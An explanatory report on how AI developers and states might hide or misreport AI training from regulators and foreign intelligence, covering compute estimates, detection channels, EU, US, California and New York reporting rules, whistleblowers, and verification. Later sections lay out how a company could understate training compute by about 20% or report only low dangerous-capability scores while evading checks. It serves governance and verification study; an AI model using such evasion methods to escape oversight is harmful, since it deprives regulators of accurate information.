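# Hiding AI development from one's own regulator and from foreign intelligence services

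## What does it mean to hide AI development, and from whom?

Hiding AI development means keeping another party from learning that a developer is building an AI system, how large the effort is, or what the finished system can do. The other party is usually a domestic regulator or a foreign intelligence service. A domestic regulator is any public body with legal power over the developer where it operates, from a national AI office to the county department that issues air permits. A company may want to hide its work from such a regulator, while a state may want to hide a programme from its rivals, whose intelligence services watch it without any legal power on its soil.

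A regulator can withhold a permit, demand records and inspect a company's sites, while a foreign intelligence service has to infer whatever it can't learn from satellites, trade data, intercepted messages and human sources. The motives for hiding also differ. A company that conceals a training run may avoid legal duties, delay or bad publicity. Between states, the issue is mostly trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that a state that limits its own AI work while a rival continues may end up at a strategic disadvantage, so governments may refuse limits they cannot check.

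xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how what a company installs can differ from what its regulator has permitted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the case. In 2024 the permits available to xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, allowed 15 temporary gas turbines at the site. In April 2025 photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35. Members of the public complained, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. The data centre's existence was public knowledge, but the extra turbines had escaped notice, and comparing the number on site with the number permitted made the excess obvious.

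Foreign observers have no permit files to consult. In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers, a construction firm in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, and on 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. Satellite images from 3 April showed that the builders had not yet finished the foundations, and the Federation's analyst saw the steel nearing completion only around August. An outsider could therefore correct the company's timetable from public images, but could not tell which chips the data centre would use. Khazna was, if anything, exaggerating its progress, whereas a state with a covert project, an AI programme that it hides from other states, would issue no press release to check.

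### The size of a frontier training run

A model acquires its abilities during training. Computers process enormous amounts of text, images or practice problems and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. This computation is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A frontier training run is the computation that produces a model at or near the most capable level of its time. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that tracks the industry, produced xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that this run would take several hundred thousand years on a 2024 iPad Pro. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020,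 so the largest runs of late 2026 are probably several times bigger.

Developers do this much arithmetic on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. They house the chips in data centres, groups of buildings with the equipment to power and cool them. The H100, which the American chip designer Nvidia released in 2022, cost about $34,000, and an AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a countertop microwave, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations each type of chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

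A rough calculation converts these units into the size of a data centre. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* uses a rated speed for the H100 of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Suppose that a developer owns 100,000 H100s and that they average a third of this speed. A run of Grok 4's size then takes about 88 days. The chips cost $3.4 billion at the release price and draw about 100 megawatts before cooling. With 20,000 chips, the same run takes more than 14 months. It takes about six days on Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, which has 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A developer who uses fewer chips to make the site less conspicuous therefore has to keep the run secret for longer.

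Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later gets better chips and algorithms. Training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. The 20,000-chip run above is already well past the nine-month limit.

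A training run costs less than the equipment it uses. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to estimate that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Such estimates include the run's energy and only the share of the hardware's working life that the run uses up. Someone who wants to hide a run must still buy or rent whole chips and put them somewhere. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had cost $18 billion and used 691 megawatts when 404 Media published *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, an article on how Epoch AI finds such sites. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build.

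The power needed for a given training run falls over time. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so the 100-megawatt run in the example would need only about 36 megawatts on the chips of three years later. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that by December 2025 a single site could repeat a run of GPT-4's size more than 20 times a month. Any fixed amount of training therefore gets easier to hide over time, but staying at the frontier does not, because the compute used in frontier runs grows far faster than chips improve.

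### Four things a developer can hide

Baker and colleagues divide checking compliance with AI rules into four tasks, which correspond roughly to four things a developer might hide: that a facility exists, what it does, how much compute a run took, and what the model can do.

The existence of the largest facilities is the hardest to conceal. Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI Data Center* that its dataset covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation against 20.2 million sold. However, it had looked for the biggest sites first and thought it unlikely that many larger ones remained. Most of the other 74% is presumably uncatalogued rather than secret. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI warned that some data centres are too obscure to have left news or rumours, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a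 significant amount of compute. Satellite pictures alone do not fill this gap, because the Federation of American Scientists found that they work well for following construction at a known address but poorly for finding data centres from scratch.

Knowing where a data centre is does not reveal what it is used for. Once the building is finished, its racks are hidden from above, and when it is operating, parked vehicles may be the only visible sign of activity. Serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research all use the same chips, so a data centre used as declared can look the same as one that is not. The tenant may also be unknown, because AI companies rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon and sometimes keep the arrangement for a particular site secret. For this reason, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*,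 treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations, which may need separate methods of detection.

A watcher who knows that a training run took place may still not know its size. When Epoch AI searched for models that might have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, several developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate, so it inferred compute from performance, such as scores on standard tests. Physical evidence is not much more precise. At Colossus, Epoch AI counted the cooling equipment and estimated a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. An error of that size hardly matters when judging whether a project is large, but it matters a good deal near a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties.

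Capability is the hardest aspect of AI development to detect, because outsiders cannot measure a model they cannot use. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which the government can test powerful new models for up to 30 days before developers plan to release them to other trusted partners. A company may never plan such a release for a system it keeps for its own use. The America First Policy Institute, in *Expert Insights*, proposes to close this gap by requiring disclosure, at any stage of development, of any system at or above the state of the art as defined by the order's classified benchmarks.

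A developer who conceals the site or its purpose is attempting a hidden run, meaning a run the watcher does not know about. Misreporting means admitting to the run or the model but giving false or incomplete figures for its compute, capabilities or use.

### Noticing, proving and acting in time

Discovery alone does not defeat concealment. The watcher has to notice that something is going on, prove it to whoever must decide, and act while action can still change the outcome. If any of these fails, the developer keeps what it wanted. The chance that concealment fails is therefore a product:

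P(concealment fails) = P(notice) × P(prove, given notice) × P(act in time, given notice and proof)

Arms control has long used a similar division. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development between two rival countries, cites a 1989 US government assessment of START, the strategic arms treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union. That assessment distinguished collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of cheating, and having timely countermeasures. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning that is early, meaning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and reliable, meaning that a violation is very likely to be detected.

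In Memphis all three steps went quickly. Someone paid for a flight, anyone could count 35 turbines and compare that number with 15, and the company gave way within months. Proof is usually harder to get. A regulator may need evidence that survives a challenge in court. An intelligence service has to persuade its own government and perhaps its allies, possibly without revealing how it knows. A large building with a heavy power supply is suggestive evidence at best.

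### The chance of noticing

A detection channel is one way a watcher might learn of a project. Wasil and colleagues list five that a state can use without the other side's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Many more are available if the watched party cooperates. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms, including a group for identifying covert projects.

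Let pᵢ be the probability that channel i reveals the project within a year. The watcher learns nothing through that channel with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the channels are independent, the probability of learning nothing through any of them is the product of these terms, and the probability of noticing is whatever remains:

P(notice within a year) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

As an illustration not based on data, a watcher might have five independent channels, each with a 20% chance per year of detecting hidden AI development. The chance that all five miss it in a given year is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the watcher has a 67% chance of noticing within one year. If each year is also an independent trial, the chance that all five miss it for three years is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, and the chance of noticing rises to 96%. If these assumptions hold, several weak channels can together make detection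 very likely.

The chance of detection depends heavily on how long the project gives off signs. Gan writes this chance as 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the average number of findings per month and w is the number of months in which a finding is still useful. The five channels above correspond to an m of about 0.093, which gives an 89% chance of detection over the two years it takes to build a very large site, but only 24% over a three-month training run. A watcher who misses the construction and the chip purchases is therefore much less likely to detect the project during the training run.

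How likely detection needs to be depends on its purpose. Modelling standards in nuclear safeguards aim for roughly a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). To reach 90% within a year, each of the five channels would need a yearly probability of about 37%, not 20%. Deterrence can work with a much lower probability. In Gan's baseline case, a 32% chance of detection within a 12-month window is enough to make cheating no better than complying, because a country that is caught loses its head start and falls back into a contested race. But that result depends on assumed payoffs, and a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time, which would do little to reassure a government that fears even one successful violation.

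Concealment fails only if a watcher notices the development, proves the case, and acts in time. Suppose, again for illustration, that a watcher who notices can prove the case half the time, and that a watcher with proof acts in time half the time. A 67% chance of noticing then gives a 17% chance that concealment fails. Better surveillance that raises the chance of noticing to 96% increases the chance of failure only to 24%. With the original surveillance, raising the chance of timely action from 50% to 90% increases the chance of failure to 30%.

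### Why channels fail together

The 96% figure is too high, because real channels are not independent. Several measure the same thing. Counts of cooling units, grid records and most outside estimates of a site's computing capacity all depend on electrical power. Customs data and financial intelligence both track equipment purchases, and both reveal less in a country that makes its own chips. If the five channels always succeeded or failed together, the watcher's chance of detection would be 20% in the first year instead of 67%, and 49% after three years instead of 96%.

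Projects also differ in how carefully their owners hide them, and that care affects every channel in every year. Suppose that half of all projects are careless, with a 35% yearly chance of exposure through each channel, and half are careful, with a 5% chance. The average is still 20%, but the chance of noticing a project picked at random is now 56% after one year and 77% after three. After three years, nearly all the careless projects have come to light, but almost half of the careful ones remain hidden, so three years without exposure are weak evidence that no careful project exists. State help makes detection even harder, since a government can close several channels at once.

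One remedy is to choose channels that depend on different things. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If someone falsifies a power reading, an engineer could still report the deception. But much of the hardware has yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. The layers that rely on people are closest to ready, though their effectiveness is hardest to estimate.

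Dependence between channels sometimes helps the watcher. If an informant names a town, the watcher can search a few buildings instead of a whole country, and a satellite image is more likely to reveal something. The formula leaves this out when the values of pᵢ are fixed, so it can either overstate or understate the chance of detection. It probably overstates it for a project whose owner has prepared against all the obvious channels.

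### When discovery comes too late

Shutting a factory that breaks the rules stops most of the harm, but once a training run has finished, its owner can copy the weights and use them even after the data centre is shut down. Late detection is a bigger problem for a rival state than for a regulator. A regulator that learns of a violation two years later can still punish a company within its jurisdiction, and the prospect of punishment may deter future violations. A rival state has no such authority and must rely on its own countermeasures, which take time.

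Gan's model quantifies that time. Two countries pause their AI development with one of them six months behind, and the follower secretly resumes. The leader keeps its lead only if the time it takes to detect the cheating and restart its own programme is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. Because computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, catching up takes 12 months at the start, but 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 after two. If the follower begins to cheat at month 12 and the leader finds out ten months later, the follower is already ahead, although the same delay would have been short enough at the start of the pause.

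Being overtaken may not be a disaster under Gan's calibration. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped. It then has nobody ahead to learn from and advances slowly on its own research. The leader restarts and is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, in month 39.6. Discovering the cheating late is disastrous in this model only if a temporary lead is itself decisive, for example because the country that holds it can use it before the other recovers.

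## What can a government learn about AI training inside its own borders?

A company that builds a large data centre has to apply for permission to build, a grid connection and, if it burns fuel on site, an air permit. Each application creates a record, usually months or years before the first training run. A domestic regulator can therefore learn of a big project while there is still time to act, from documents that a foreign intelligence service would have to steal or do without. But legislators wrote few of these rules with AI in mind, and the records describe buildings, machines and money, and rarely show what the chips are computing.

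### The records a data centre leaves

The details vary from place to place, but the main records in the United States and Europe are broadly these:

| Record | What it reveals | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building permits | Location, floor area, and the electrical and cooling plant on the drawings | The tenant, if a landlord applied; the chips that go in later |
| Grid connection and meter readings | The load the owner wants and by when; later, the power the site uses | What the chips compute; power that the site generates itself |
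| Air permits | The number and size of turbines and backup generators | The computing equipment that the power feeds |
| Water permits | Volumes of water taken and discharged | The size of a site whose cooling system uses little water |
| Customs declarations | The importer, and the type and value of the goods | Chips made at home; where imported chips go after they arrive |
| Tax filings | Spending on equipment and buildings | Anything current, since companies file after the year ends |
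| Company accounts | Total investment, leases and large commitments | The cost of a single run; many private American companies publish no accounts |

Electricity records are the most useful of these, because the grid operator has to know the load in advance and the meter then measures it. A regulator can use the readings to estimate the most training a site can do. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example, which draw about 100 megawatts, would reach the European legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 42 hours and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ in about 17 and a half days. The regulator would know that the owner could pass either threshold within three weeks, but not whether it had done so, because serving customers also takes a lot of power.

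The pattern of power consumption may reveal a little more. In a big training run, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while the power used to serve customers tends to follow the working day. Such patterns are hard to turn into evidence. Baker and colleagues list predicting the power use of a given workload as an open research problem, and a site that mixes training with other work would be even harder to interpret.

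A training run can also reach the legal thresholds with little power by the standards of the power industry. About 6,400 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months, the longest run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile, using 6.4 megawatts before cooling. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need a tenth of that. Power records are therefore good for finding sites that could train a frontier model, but much worse for finding every run that a law covers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, similarly concludes that frontier-scale data centres are too big to hide from grid monitoring and satellites, but that training above a legal threshold does not have to happen at one conspicuous site. Rahman recommends adding chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing and compulsory registration of computing clusters.

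Air permits offer a rough check on the electricity figures. Operators usually install enough backup generators to run their essential equipment during a power cut, and a permit application lists the size of each one. An operator who can tolerate an interrupted training run may install fewer, so the permit would understate the site's electricity use. Permits matter more where turbines supply the main power, as at xAI's site in Memphis, because the utility's meter doesn't record electricity generated on site.

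Financial records are more likely to reveal that someone is building a data center than what they are training in it. A single training run costs far less than the site that hosts it, and accounts that give the year's investment as one total don't list it separately. Customs officers see imported servers, but tariff codes mostly group them with other computers, and the importer may be a server manufacturer or a cloud company instead of the AI developer.

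No single official sees all of this. A county may hold the air permit, a private utility may hold the meter readings, and a national tax authority may hold the tax returns. American federal law forbids the tax authority to share returns except for listed purposes. An AI office may have no right to see any of these records. The state can therefore hold enough information to identify a project without anyone in government having combined it. In Memphis, the county had xAI's permit application for 15 turbines, but it took aerial photographs and public complaints to show that the company had installed far more.

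### The EU AI Act

AI-specific laws require information about the model itself, and most rely on the company to provide it. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking declared computing, which its owner has reported, and finding undeclared computing. The European Union's AI Act gives officials strong powers over declared models but few for finding undeclared ones.

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The law then treats it as a model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The provider, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. *Article 52*, in the Commission's consolidated text, requires this within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that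 it will. The provider must notify the Commission even if it argues that its model is an exception.

That deadline can give the Commission notice well before training ends. According to a recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles, companies allocate computing power in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Even a company that waited until its model had crossed would have to report fairly soon. On the 100,000 chips of the example, a run of Grok 4's size would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on its second day, so the company would have to notify the Commission by about day 16 of 88.

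However, the duty depends on where a company sells its model, not where it trains it. The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the text of Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The definition of such a model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu also reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that trains a model in Texas for sale in France must therefore notify the Commission, while one that trains a model in France only for its own research may not have to. As a result, the Commission's list of notified models does not reliably show which models companies train in the EU.

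Once the Commission knows of a model, Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand the technical documentation that providers must keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. Annex XI requires that documentation to include the compute used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. An official could compare the energy figure with a utility's meter readings, if the data centre were in Europe and the utility shared them. This is one of the few cases where disclosures under the AI rules and the older records could be used to check each other.

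If documents are not enough, *Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself, to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out what an evaluation can involve. Officials or the experts they appoint may ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, with as much access as the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what they tested. A company would find it hard to misrepresent a model's capabilities to an evaluator who has the weights.

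All of this applies to a particular model and a particular provider. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody has notified it about, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. But it has to find out about the model first, and access to a known model's hosting infrastructure does not include a right to search data centres for others.

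The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave inspectors somewhat better access. Its new Article 75a sets out how the AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU. Officials may enter, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company resists. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

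This power covers AI systems, meaning finished products, and the Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over models. *Article 75* limits the AI Office's remit mainly to systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on the company's own model, and to systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Inspectors at a chatbot company might well find records of other training. The Act lets them use what they find only for the Act's purposes, which presumably include enforcing the rules on models. A company that trains a model and sells nothing has no product to inspect, and most of the leading developers train their models outside the EU.

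The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models only since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access, without first proving what the provider was hiding. Baker and colleagues note that the nuclear non-proliferation regime treats states that refuse to cooperate in a similar way.

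The implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the conduct if it was continuous. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a total of ten years unless a court case suspends it. A continuing failure to notify would probably count as continuous conduct, so a company could not wait for the period to run out. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. The regulation's one example is keeping a model off the market, which would do little about a model that its owner uses only internally. For now the Commission prefers technical dialogues with providers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where they fail.

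### Federal reporting in the United States

The United States briefly had something closer to a register of training runs. As Rahman recounts, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers also had to disclose their cybersecurity and risk management practices. The order covered planned and ongoing training, so a company had to report a qualifying run even if it never released the model.

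The order also required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. Officials still relied on companies to report themselves, but they could have compared the addresses with building and power records. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty.

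The present federal arrangement relies on commitments that companies made on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

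An auditor inside a company could learn about unreleased models and computing budgets, which building permits don't show. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and without a law behind the Accord, the company can also limit what the auditor sees. How much the government learns will depend on what auditors have to report to it. The Accord and the review under Executive Order 14409 are both voluntary, so neither replaces the duty that ended in 2025.

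### California and New York

California is home to several leading developers, and its law now requires more than federal law does. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, which makes it harder to calculate. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold. Most of the law's requirements apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

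California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments. Release means making the model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company does not require a report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

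The state can learn from these summaries that a company is using a powerful model it has not released and is worried enough to have studied the risks, which satellites and permits cannot reveal. The summaries do not have to include the size of a training run or the data centre where it took place, and SB 53 does not require anyone to announce a run. A well-funded laboratory with no products and little revenue could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without having to submit internal-use summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

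The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows the state's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government and other state agencies. That provision does not mention the internal-use summaries.

SB 53 gives no official the right to test a model or enter a data centre. The Attorney General can use general powers to subpoena records, but needs some reason to open an investigation. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to report or makes a false statement, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The section sets no penalty for smaller developers. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with 3% or more under the EU Act.

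New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so New York will receive much of the information that California already gets. New York will learn of safety incidents sooner than California, because companies must report them within 72 hours, according to the governor's press release, cited in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

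New York may also eventually ask companies for more. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. The rules the office writes will largely determine how much it can examine beyond what companies choose to send.

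### Employees who report what the company does not

Staff can tell the authorities about a project their employer has left out of its reports. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who takes concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

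Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Data centre technicians would usually not qualify, although they may be among the first to notice an unexplained cluster. Europe protects a wider group, because Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and that directive covers contractors as well as employees.

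California's general whistleblower law also protects other staff who report a breach of the law. But SB 53 does not require developers to announce a training run, so keeping one secret is not in itself a breach, and a technician who reported it might have no violation to cite.

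## Is it easier to misreport a training run than to hide it?

A company that hides a training run has to conceal everything the run needs, from the chips and the electricity to the staff, while one that misreports a run can leave nearly all of that in plain view. It can apply for its permits, pay its power bill and announce its model, and conceal only one fact, such as how much computing the last stages of training took or how the model scored on a test of weapons knowledge.

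Misreporting a training run also requires fewer people to keep quiet than hiding one. Builders, utility staff, chip suppliers and engineers all come into contact with a hidden site, and many of them work for other organisations. With a false figure, only the people who know both the true number and the reported one have to keep quiet. Suppose each person who shares a secret has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a given year. With five people, the secret comes out about 5% of the time, and with 500, more than 99% of the time. The real gap is probably smaller, because an electrician at a hidden site may not know there is anything to expose. But the number of accomplices still matters a good deal, and Baker and colleagues argue that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

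A larger group may know part of the secret. The engineers who ran the later training know how long it took, but they don't usually see what the legal department sent to the regulator. If the filing is confidential, they can't compare it with their own records. Publication makes a false report easier to detect. The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so an engineer who knows that a model passed the threshold could notice that the list omits it.

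The two strategies also leave different evidence. A hidden site is physical evidence for as long as it stands. Misreporting leaves computer logs, cloud invoices, copies of the model saved during training, staff messages about the figure, and the false report itself. Some of these traces can disappear, and a US official has alleged that the Chinese developer DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the chips it had used.

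### Two ways to calculate training compute

Analysts estimate training compute in two ways, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models accept both. One method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, in effect, the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) while the model makes its prediction, then about four more while the training software works out how to correct the weights. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by six gives 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta published. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula.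 An outsider who knows such a model's full size but not the share it uses can misjudge its training compute by a factor of ten.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% for the main training of its largest Llama 3 model. Interruptions also complicate the measure of training time. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions over one 54-day stretch of that run, although it kept the chips doing useful training more than 90% of the time.

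### A 20% understatement

A company might train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 9×10²⁴ FLOP, 10% below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The company then has the model write practice problems and solutions and trains it further on the best of them, which takes another 2×10²⁴ FLOP, a plausible amount for a well-funded developer. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because there are no weights to correct, so this much computing would let the model write up to ten trillion tokens. The total is now 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, 10% above the threshold.

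The extra work counts under EU law. A recital of the AI Act includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total, and the Commission's guidelines do too. A company that reported only the original 9×10²⁴ would understate its compute by 18% and escape the duties that come with systemic risk.

The guidelines also allow for honest error. A provider may use any estimation method as long as, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a reported 9×10²⁴, that range is 6.3×10²⁴ to 1.17×10²⁵, which includes the true total of 1.1×10²⁵. The company would still be breaking the rules if it deliberately left out a stage of training, because it would not be using its best judgement. But an official who saw only the two numbers could not tell the omission from an ordinary error.

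Data centre records would not be enough to establish whether the declaration was accurate. Suppose the company uses 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and achieves 40% utilisation. The declared training would take 26 days and the true total 32. An official with the meter readings would have to notice about six extra days of work at a site that was probably busy before and after the run.

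An official who knew that the training had lasted exactly 32 days would still not know how many operations the chips had performed. The total would be 8.3×10²⁴ at 30% utilisation and about 1.4×10²⁵ at 50%. If the company claimed 33% utilisation, its declared total would be consistent with 32 days of training. An outside observer knows less, because they must also estimate the site's power use. An outside estimate could be anywhere from half to twice the true total if it combined an error as large as Epoch AI's range for Colossus with the uncertainty about utilisation.

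A company can understate its training compute only so far before other evidence might expose it. A company that trained with 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips but reported 10²⁵ would have used the chips for about 290 days instead of 29, and would have to account for the other 260. It could say that the chips were serving customers, but sales records or network traffic might contradict it. The model would also probably perform much better than others trained with the declared amount of compute. Outside records can therefore expose an undeclared data centre, and perhaps a tenfold understatement, but they will miss an understatement of 20%.

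Closing that gap requires access to the computers. Baker and colleagues describe a method called compute accounting. Inspectors rerun samples of the declared training on trusted machines to confirm that they give the same result, then check that all the declared work adds up to the total estimated from sensors at the data centre. To know what total to expect, inspectors would have to calculate the best utilisation a given job could achieve on a given cluster, which nobody can yet do reliably.

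Developers of the largest models have little to gain from slightly understating their training compute. Grok 4 used about 50 times the compute of the EU's threshold and five times that of California's, so a 20% understatement would not have freed xAI from any duty. A frontier developer has much more to gain from misreporting what its model can do.

### What companies report about capabilities

A capability test can give very different results depending on how the tester runs it. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of single attempts. Given 20 independent attempts, it would succeed at least once 88% of the time. A company could truthfully report either number, and a regulator who saw only the 10% might conclude that the model needed no special safeguards. The score also changes with the tools, instructions and extra training the model is given.

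Companies already choose which results to report when they want a high score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. Tests for dangerous abilities create the opposite incentive, since a low score may spare the company some expensive precautions. A company that sells its model has to be careful about selecting low scores to report, because customers can run their own tests and compare the results with what it told the regulator.

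No customer can do that with a model the company keeps for itself. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it had an unreleased system called Model 2, slightly more capable overall than its Claude Mythos 5. Staff used both models "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. The report described the situation as of 15 July and came out a month later, so outsiders learned about Model 2 when Anthropic chose to tell them, and they had to rely on the company's description.

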